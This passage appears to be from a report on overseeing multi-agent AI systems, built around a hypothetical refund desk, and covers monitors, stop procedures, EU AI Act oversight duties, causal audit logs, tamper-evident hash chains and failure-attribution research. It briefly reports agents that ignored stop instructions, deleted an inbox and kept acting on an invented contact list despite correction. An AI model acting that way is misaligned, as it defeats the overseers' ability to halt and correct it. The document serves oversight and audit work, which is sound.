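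Refunds may be harder to check than commands. An instruction to delete a database looks dangerous by itself, but "refund €240, parcel never arrived" looks ordinary until somebody opens the carrier's record. A monitor that reviews refunds would therefore need access to that record. It may also repeat the agents' mistakes if it runs on the same model as they do, a risk that Reid and colleagues raise about models that grade other models.

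Monitors also miss some misconduct. Anthropic says its check doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its software returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The refund desk could likewise pass a case to an employee after repeated blocks, so that the agents don't keep trying variations of a blocked action.

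For the refund desk, code seems best for enforcing fixed limits, and a model seems best for comparing each proposal with the original records. Supervisors could then spend their time on refunds above €50, unresolved objections and a random sample. The sample should include cases the monitor approved, so that supervisors can find out what it misses.

### Stopping case 4417

Suppose the supervisor approves the €60 refund at 10:05 on day 11 and realises a minute later that it belongs to a different order. The approval is already on the event bus, the payment agent may be drafting the transfer, and a request may be on its way to the bank.

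Telling agents to stop is unreliable. Ting Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and didn't stop when told to. Reid and colleagues describe four agents in a public experiment that spent four days looking for a contact list that one of them had invented, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

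A bus adds another problem. A stop message may have to wait behind other messages, and an agent that works in sequence won't read it until it has finished its current task. The stop therefore has to work through the software around the agents:

1. **Hold the case.** The payment service marks case 4417 as held and refuses any new payment for it. This works even if the payment agent has already read the approval.
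2. **Pause the subscribers.** The software stops giving the agents events from this case. Pausing the agents completely would delay every other customer, so the shop should do that only if the fault may affect many cases.
3. **Revoke the credentials.** The shop cancels the payment agent's token for this refund, in case a running copy of the agent still has it.
4. **Settle half-finished actions.** An employee asks the bank about the request with the key "case-4417-refund-1". If the bank has paid, the shop has to ask for the money back or accept the loss. If the bank has no record, the payment's status stays unknown until the longest possible delay has passed.
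5. **Cancel the old approval before restarting.** The payment service has to refuse that approval permanently, because it stays on the bus.

An agent may also have started helpers of its own. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an agent also shut down every helper below it, and that each helper have a time limit in case the shutdown signal gets lost.

Switching everything off isn't necessarily safe. If the shop stops between the payment and the email, the customer receives €60 without an explanation. If it stops for longer than the bank keeps idempotency keys, resending an unanswered payment request could pay the customer twice. For each step, somebody has to decide in advance what the shop must finish and what it can leave unfinished.

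A short delay would make many of these steps unnecessary. Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before deals between companies become final. The refund desk could similarly wait an hour between approval and payment, which would hardly matter in a two-week case. The supervisor who noticed the mistake at 10:06 could then cancel the refund before any request went to the bank.

### Oversight within one company and between several

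The framework that Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute published in August 2026 sorts systems by who governs the agents. The controls available to a company depend on this:

| Who governs the agents | Example | Main problem for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | the shop's five agents | too much activity, with the reasons spread over many agents |
| Several organisations with shared rules | the shop's and the carrier's agents, under a contract | each company can see only its own agents |
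| No common authority | a stranger's agent that files a complaint | the shop may not know whose agent it is, or that it is an agent |

One recommendation for oversight within a single organisation is to set a maximum workload for each reviewer. The organisation would track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one, and how often they overrule the agents. If the workload exceeds the limit, the organisation would have to slow the process, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

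Reid and colleagues also suggest planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. This is probably the most useful measure, because a high approval rate could mean either that the agents are good or that nobody is reading the requests. The planted cases must not lead to real payments, and they should be about as rare as real errors so that reviewers don't look out for them. Reid and colleagues would also leave some ordinary decisions to people, who might otherwise lose the skill to judge the unusual ones.

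A company can oversee its own agents perfectly and still miss faults in other companies' agents. If a fault in the carrier's agent marks late parcels as delivered on time, twenty shops may each see a few odd complaints, but none will have enough to suspect the carrier. Reid and colleagues propose that the companies share incident reports, build common monitoring that combines their data, and test their agents together before use. All this requires competitors to agree on what to share, and one shop can't impose that agreement.

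When agents share no common authority, Reid and colleagues advise treating unknown agents as potentially hostile and either restricting what one's own agents can do or relying on voluntary standards that both sides can verify. A shop can end up in this situation without choosing to, because a customer may use an agent to fill in the complaint form. Reid and colleagues present all these controls as options for companies and don't measure how much harm each would prevent.

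### What the EU's AI Act requires

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
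- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a company could probably combine rules, monitoring and sampling. But a supervisor with 30 seconds per request and no access to the evidence could hardly interpret the output correctly. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt from this rule.

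The high-risk uses in *Annex III* include choosing job applicants, evaluating workers, deciding on public benefits, scoring people's credit, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. Ordinary retail refunds and supplier payments aren't on the list. But an AI system that the shop used to evaluate its supervisors' performance could fall under the rules on managing workers.

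According to the law firm William Fry, the Commission's guidelines, which were still a draft in mid-2026, treat a system with a broad purpose as high-risk as a whole if that purpose includes one high-risk use. A customer-service system that handled refunds and also scored customers' credit would probably be high-risk for this reason.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

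Companies that want to prepare still lack most of the detailed standards. A system that conforms to the official harmonised standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. By October 2026, only one of these standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

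## Reconstructing why a chain of actions happened

Some wrong refunds will get past every supervisor and monitor, and someone will have to explain them. Suppose the shop had refunded the full €240 in case 4417, for a parcel that was only six days late. An auditor reviewing the case in June would want to know what happened, what caused it, and on what grounds and authority the shop paid.

An event log is enough to establish what happened, because it lists the events in order with their times, publishers and amounts. To establish what caused each event, an auditor also needs a record of which event triggered it. The log usually doesn't include an agent's grounds for acting or its authority to do so. To establish those, the business has to keep the prompt each agent received, the documents it retrieved, the model version and the permissions that applied at the time.

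### Following the refund back

Every event in the case carries the correlation identifier 4417, so one search returns the whole history. In terms of Lamport's "happened before" relation, a list of these events in time order shows at most which earlier events could have influenced the payment, not which ones caused it.

A causation identifier is the identifier of the event that a program was responding to. When an agent handles an event and publishes a new one, the software around it copies the correlation identifier and puts the old event's own identifier in a "caused by" field. The auditor can then start from the payment and work back:

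| Event | Identifier | Caused by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund sent | e207-55 | 9d13-40 | €240 |
| refund approved | 9d13-40 | 64fa-12 | €240 |
| refund proposed | 64fa-12 | 0b7e-31 | €240 |
| evidence collected | 0b7e-31 | 3a90-27 | parcel never arrived |
| delivery record received | 3a90-27 | missing | delivered on 26 February |

The carrier's record has a delivery date, but the evidence agent wrote in its summary that there was no delivery, so the error started with the evidence agent. The chain stops at the carrier's record because the carrier's system didn't copy the shop's identifiers. This doesn't matter here because the record is correct, but if it were wrong, the auditor would have to ask the carrier.

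Suppose the shop had kept only the case number. The evidence agent crashed after publishing and started over, so the log contains two summaries a minute apart, one right and one wrong, and the €240 proposal comes after both. The decision agent may have relied on the wrong summary, or it may have read the right one and misapplied the refund policy. The auditor can't tell which, so the shop doesn't know which agent to fix.

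A decision can rest on several events, such as the carrier's record and a customer's photograph, so the "caused by" field should hold a list. Even if the list includes everything the software delivered to the agent, it doesn't show what the agent used. It can also miss information that was already in the agent's context, as in Khan's test of read logging.

### What the auditor needs besides events

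The links lead to the evidence agent but don't explain its mistake. If the shop kept the agent's full input, the auditor might find that a search had also returned the record for order 58231, whose parcel the carrier really did lose. The shop could then fix the search. Without the input, the shop might blame the model and replace it, and the search would keep returning the wrong records.

| Question | Record that answers it |
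|---|---|
| What information did the evidence agent have? | its full prompt and copies of the retrieved documents |
| What software produced the summary? | versions of the model, the instructions and the tools |
| Which rules applied? | the refund policy and approval limit in force that day |
| Could this supervisor approve €240? | the supervisor's login and permissions at that time |
| What did the supervisor see? | the contents of the approval screen |
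| Did the money move? | the bank's record, found by its idempotency key |

Links to live records aren't enough, because the customer's file or the policy may have changed by June.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much these extra records help. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had a model search each record for the step that caused the failure. With the full record and the correct answer to the task, the model named the right step 30% of the time. This fell to 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 17% when the description of the system was also removed. Its accuracy in naming the responsible agent fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%. They also reviewed an older set of 184 failures that recorded only what the agents wrote, and judged that developers couldn't reliably explain at least 21% of them.

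*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes a reusable software component that records both what an agent did and why. Recording why is difficult because neither repeating the decision nor asking the agent gives a reliable answer.

### Repeating the decision

If the auditor reruns the evidence agent's original prompt on the same model and the new run correctly reports a late delivery, that doesn't show that the prompt was harmless in March. Models sample their output, so the same situation can lead to quite different tool calls, as Mostafavi (2026) explains in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*. The provider may also have retired the model, so a rerun may be impossible. A workflow engine's replay doesn't help either, because it only returns the stored summary.

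Running the prompt many times is more informative than running it once. On a test copy with no access to the bank, the auditor could run the prompt 100 times unchanged and 100 times without the stray record for order 58231. If "never arrived" appeared in 70 of the runs with the record and 2 of the runs without it, the record would very probably be the cause. Chen and colleagues similarly restarted failed runs from a suspected step and tested what would have changed the outcome. This raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30.3% to 33.3%, a fairly small gain for the effort of keeping a working copy of the system.

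### Asking the agent

The auditor could also ask the evidence agent why it wrote that the parcel never arrived. The model would generate a new explanation from the question and whatever records it receives. It has no stored memory of the computation behind its earlier answer, and another model with the same records could write an equally convincing explanation. The PocketOS founder's article about the deleted database has "It Confessed in Writing" in its title. Such a confession may well be accurate about what the agent did, which the log can confirm, but it is weak evidence of why the agent did it.

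Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is somewhat better evidence because it can influence the action, but it can still leave out something that mattered. For example, a decision agent that offers less to customers who mention an illness would probably give only the delay and the price as its reasons.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testable explanations from stories that merely rationalise an outcome. An agent's stated reason is useful as a lead. If the evidence agent says it relied on a record of a lost parcel, the auditor can look for that record in the prompt and repeat the runs without it.

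### How a log can reveal tampering

An auditor also has to trust the log, and the people who run it may have a reason to change it. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character produces a different fingerprint, and finding a second text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. In a hash chain, every entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. Here is a chain with three entries and invented, shortened fingerprints:

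| Entry | Text | Fingerprint of previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €240 proposed | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | €240 approved | 7c1e | b094 |
| 3 | €240 sent | b094 | 52da |

Suppose somebody changes entry 1 to "€60 proposed", so that the supervisor seems to have raised the amount. The fingerprint of entry 1 becomes e3f8, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e, which exposes the change. The forger can write e3f8 into entry 2, but that changes entry 2's fingerprint, so entry 3 needs a new value too. The chain is then consistent again, and only somebody who kept a copy of 52da elsewhere could detect the forgery. Without such a copy, changing entry 3 would be even easier, because no later entry depends on it.

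### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a hash chain with a public copy of its fingerprints. For every action, their recorder stores:

- the action the model proposed;
- the policy checks and their results;
- any human approval;
- the command that actually ran;
- its effects;
- the sources the agent used and the environment it ran in;
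- the versions of the software;
- the agent that delegated the task, with a pointer to the event behind it.

The pointer works much like a causation identifier. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models, it may contain private material, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

After each group of 100 events, the recorder builds a Merkle tree by repeatedly combining the events' fingerprints in pairs until one remains. It links that final fingerprint to the previous group's and publishes the result on a public blockchain. An outsider then needs only about seven fingerprints, instead of all 100, to confirm that an event belongs to the group.

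Bindschaedler and colleagues tested tamper detection by altering a log of 10,000 invented events at ten positions. The plain hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those at the last event. Grouping the events exposed these too. Only publication exposed forgeries that consisted of a second, internally consistent history.

Recording an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing the fingerprints of 100,000 events would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. On the cheaper network, a retailer with 10,000 cases a day and nine events per case would pay about $2 and store 46 megabytes each day.

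The labelled fields also made the log easier to search. A text search of the ordinary log for one policy check returned 79 entries, of which one was right. A search by field returned only the right one. The researchers planted the incidents and wrote the searches themselves, so an investigator with a good conventional logging system would see a smaller difference.

The recorder can't prove that its log is complete. If an agent bypasses the recorder and contacts the bank directly, no entry appears. Nor can the recorder prove that an entry is true. The log could show that the evidence agent published "parcel never arrived" on day 5, but not whether the parcel arrived. An attacker who takes over the machine can write false entries from then on. The published fingerprints are also of little use if the shop loses the events themselves.

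Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain to be enough for internal audits if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. They recommend public anchoring for disputes between companies that haven't agreed on a neutral party. Most businesses therefore don't need a blockchain. The refund desk could send the last hash of each day to its outside accountant.

### Software that names the step at fault

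An auditor can't trace a thousand wrong refunds by hand, so researchers are building software that analyzes a failed run and identifies the agent and step responsible. *Fine-MFA* (2026) gives an example from a reimbursement task. A worksheet lists an employee's grade as B, but the agent reads it as A at step 26. The agent then applies the wrong allowance at step 75, and the inflated amount first appears at step 83.

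In 2025, software that tried to identify which step caused a failure was mostly wrong. *AgenTracer* found that leading reasoning models were generally less than 10% accurate at this task. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the methods originally reported for Who&When, an early test set, found the right step in 25.5% of failures in one half of the set and 8.8% in the other.

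Newer methods do considerably better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps relied on the results of earlier ones, then traces the failure back through the map. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) also checks whether each agent used its source faithfully, which separates an agent that introduces an error from one that passes it on. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no language model. It learns from labelled failures which words and word fragments tend to mark the faulty step.

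The table shows how often each method named exactly the right step. Planted failures mostly come from *Who&When Pro*, which repeats a successful run up to some point and then inserts an error. The test sets differ, so the rows don't rank the methods:

| Method | Natural failures | Planted failures |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 53% | 80% |
| Guo and colleagues | 31% and 54% | 57% to 81% |
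| Duan and colleagues | 27% and 37% | 91% |

Naming the agent is easier. Deng and colleagues managed it in 72% of natural failures.

The scores on natural failures are the better guide for a refund desk, because planted errors seem to be recognisable by their form. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words, their program still found 87% of the planted errors. Guo and colleagues found that a log field revealed the planted step in 636 of 811 runs, and removed that field before testing. Familiarity with the agent software also matters. Duan and colleagues' program found the faulty step in 49.0% of runs on software it hadn't seen in training, while always choosing the last step would have scored 49.4%.

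A shortlist of steps may be more useful than a single guess. On one set of natural failures, the program's three best guesses included the right step 78% of the time. Three random guesses would have included it 35% of the time, because those runs had only about nine steps each.

### Disagreements about who is to blame

Some of the remaining error comes from the question itself, because even experts answer it differently. When experts first labelled the failures independently for Chen and colleagues, they agreed fairly well on the agent (0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on the step (0.64).

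Researchers also define fault in different ways. Most look for the earliest error that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed, which in case 4417 is the evidence agent's summary. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later checker if its job was to catch such errors. Under their definition, the supervisor would be at fault if it was supposed to open the carrier's record before approving €240.

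Sometimes there may be no faulty step. Three agents gave one customer credits of €15, €25 and then €30. Leaving out either the €25 or the €30 credit would have kept the total within €50, but the €25 credit brought the total to only €40 when it was given.

The tests also assume that agents take turns. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states the usual condition that exactly one agent acts at each step. On a message bus, several agents can act at once, so a run may have no single sequence of steps to search. Causation identifiers would help by recording which earlier steps each step used, which the methods of Deng and colleagues and Guo and colleagues have to infer from the text. But these links aren't enough. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, adding links alone gave mixed results, while also checking how each agent used its source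 gained a further 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

### An agent as auditor

Ma and colleagues tested an agent that looks for broken company rules instead of a single faulty step. It read 100 recorded runs of their simulated workflows, of which 44 contained the failure the researchers were studying. Under the full procedure, the auditor had to fill in a structured report that cited the recorded steps behind each finding. For comparison, one auditor got a simple prompt and answered in free text:

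| Auditor | Flagged, of 44 runs with the failure | Flagged, of 56 other runs | Findings with checkable citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full procedure | 44 | 33 | 80 of 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, free text | 43 | 42 | 42 of 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, full procedure | 44 | 28 | 83 of 85 |
| Kimi K2.6, full procedure | 41 | 22 | 70 of 73 |
| Grok 4.20, full procedure | 18 | 10 | 21 of 28 |

The procedure hardly changed how many of the 44 failures GPT-5.6 Sol found, but it made the findings much easier to check. A checkable citation only points to a step that exists in the record, so somebody still has to judge whether that step supports the finding.

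An auditor that flagged every run would also score 44 out of 44, so the 33 other runs matter. The auditor was free to report any problem it noticed, so flags on those runs aren't necessarily false alarms. In a later batch of repaired workflows, it made 30 findings beyond the targeted failures. Ma and colleagues classified 14 as related risks, 14 as operational failures and 2 as unproven leads.

At the same rate, a retailer with 10,000 ordinary cases a day would get findings in about 5,900 of them, too many to handle even if most of the findings are real. The simulated workflows made failures easy, so the real figure could be much lower, but for now such an auditor seems more useful for explaining refunds that somebody already suspects than for screening every refund.

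### Who keeps the trail in one piece

Much of the technology for linking records across programs already exists. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing work through software, records each piece of work as a "span" with the identifier of the span that started it. All spans of one request share a trace identifier. The starting span's identifier corresponds roughly to the causation identifier on a bus, and the trace identifier to the correlation identifier. Spans can also be linked to connect work that has several causes or starts days later.

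An auditor can't rely on such traces alone. Developers mainly use them to find bugs, so they often keep only a sample, and they may leave out prompts because these contain personal data. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that tracing tools depend on the operator being honest, since the operator both writes and reads the log and could alter it.

Someone also has to ensure that all the agents use the identifiers. Guidance from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 makes the operator of the orchestration layer responsible for this, including where a trail crosses company boundaries. The guidance also recommends recording agents' reasoning, which Agent Flight Recorder leaves out.

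In a fixed process, the team that runs the workflow engine is the clear owner of the record. It already has a history of every step and its result, and has to add the prompts. A design with one acting agent also has an obvious owner. Choreography has no orchestration layer, so five agents may be run by five teams. Each team can keep a perfect log of its own agent's work while nobody is responsible for recording the links between agents.

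The team that runs the bus is the most natural substitute. It can reject any event that lacks a case number or a cause, but it can't see the agents' prompts or check what they retrieved. So the shop would need a common rule on which records each team keeps, and one person who regularly picks a finished case and tries to trace it from the payment back to the complaint. The carrier's contract would also have to require its system to return the shop's identifiers.

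### What the law requires and what privacy limits

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and the companies that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't prescribe hash chains or any other cryptographic protection. An ordinary refund desk falls outside these duties but still needs records for disputes.

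A message bus may delete a case's early events before the case ends. Kafka deletes events after seven days by default, so the complaint that opened case 4417 could be gone before the supervisor approved the refund.

Disk space is a fairly small obstacle. If each case involved 20 model calls with 50 kilobytes of text each, 10,000 cases a day would produce 10 gigabytes daily, or about 1.8 terabytes in six months. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because the prompts contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and sometimes details of an illness. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it, and often gives people a right to have it erased.

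Erasing an entry would break a hash chain, so Agent Flight Recorder keeps only fingerprints and basic details in the chain and stores the encrypted contents separately. Destroying the key makes the contents unreadable and leaves the chain intact. But the recorder derives the keys for a group of events from one group key, so erasing a single customer's data means destroying or replacing a key that also protects other customers' records. A separate random key for each case would avoid this. Whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining details reveal.

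A shop could also store less by keeping full prompts only for refunds above €50 and a random sample of the others. For the rest, it would keep only events, versions and approvals. That would be enough for most disputes, but it would discard the prompt behind the €45 refund in which the evidence agent left out the express fee. If the customer complained in June, the auditor could find out which agent left out the fee, but probably not why.
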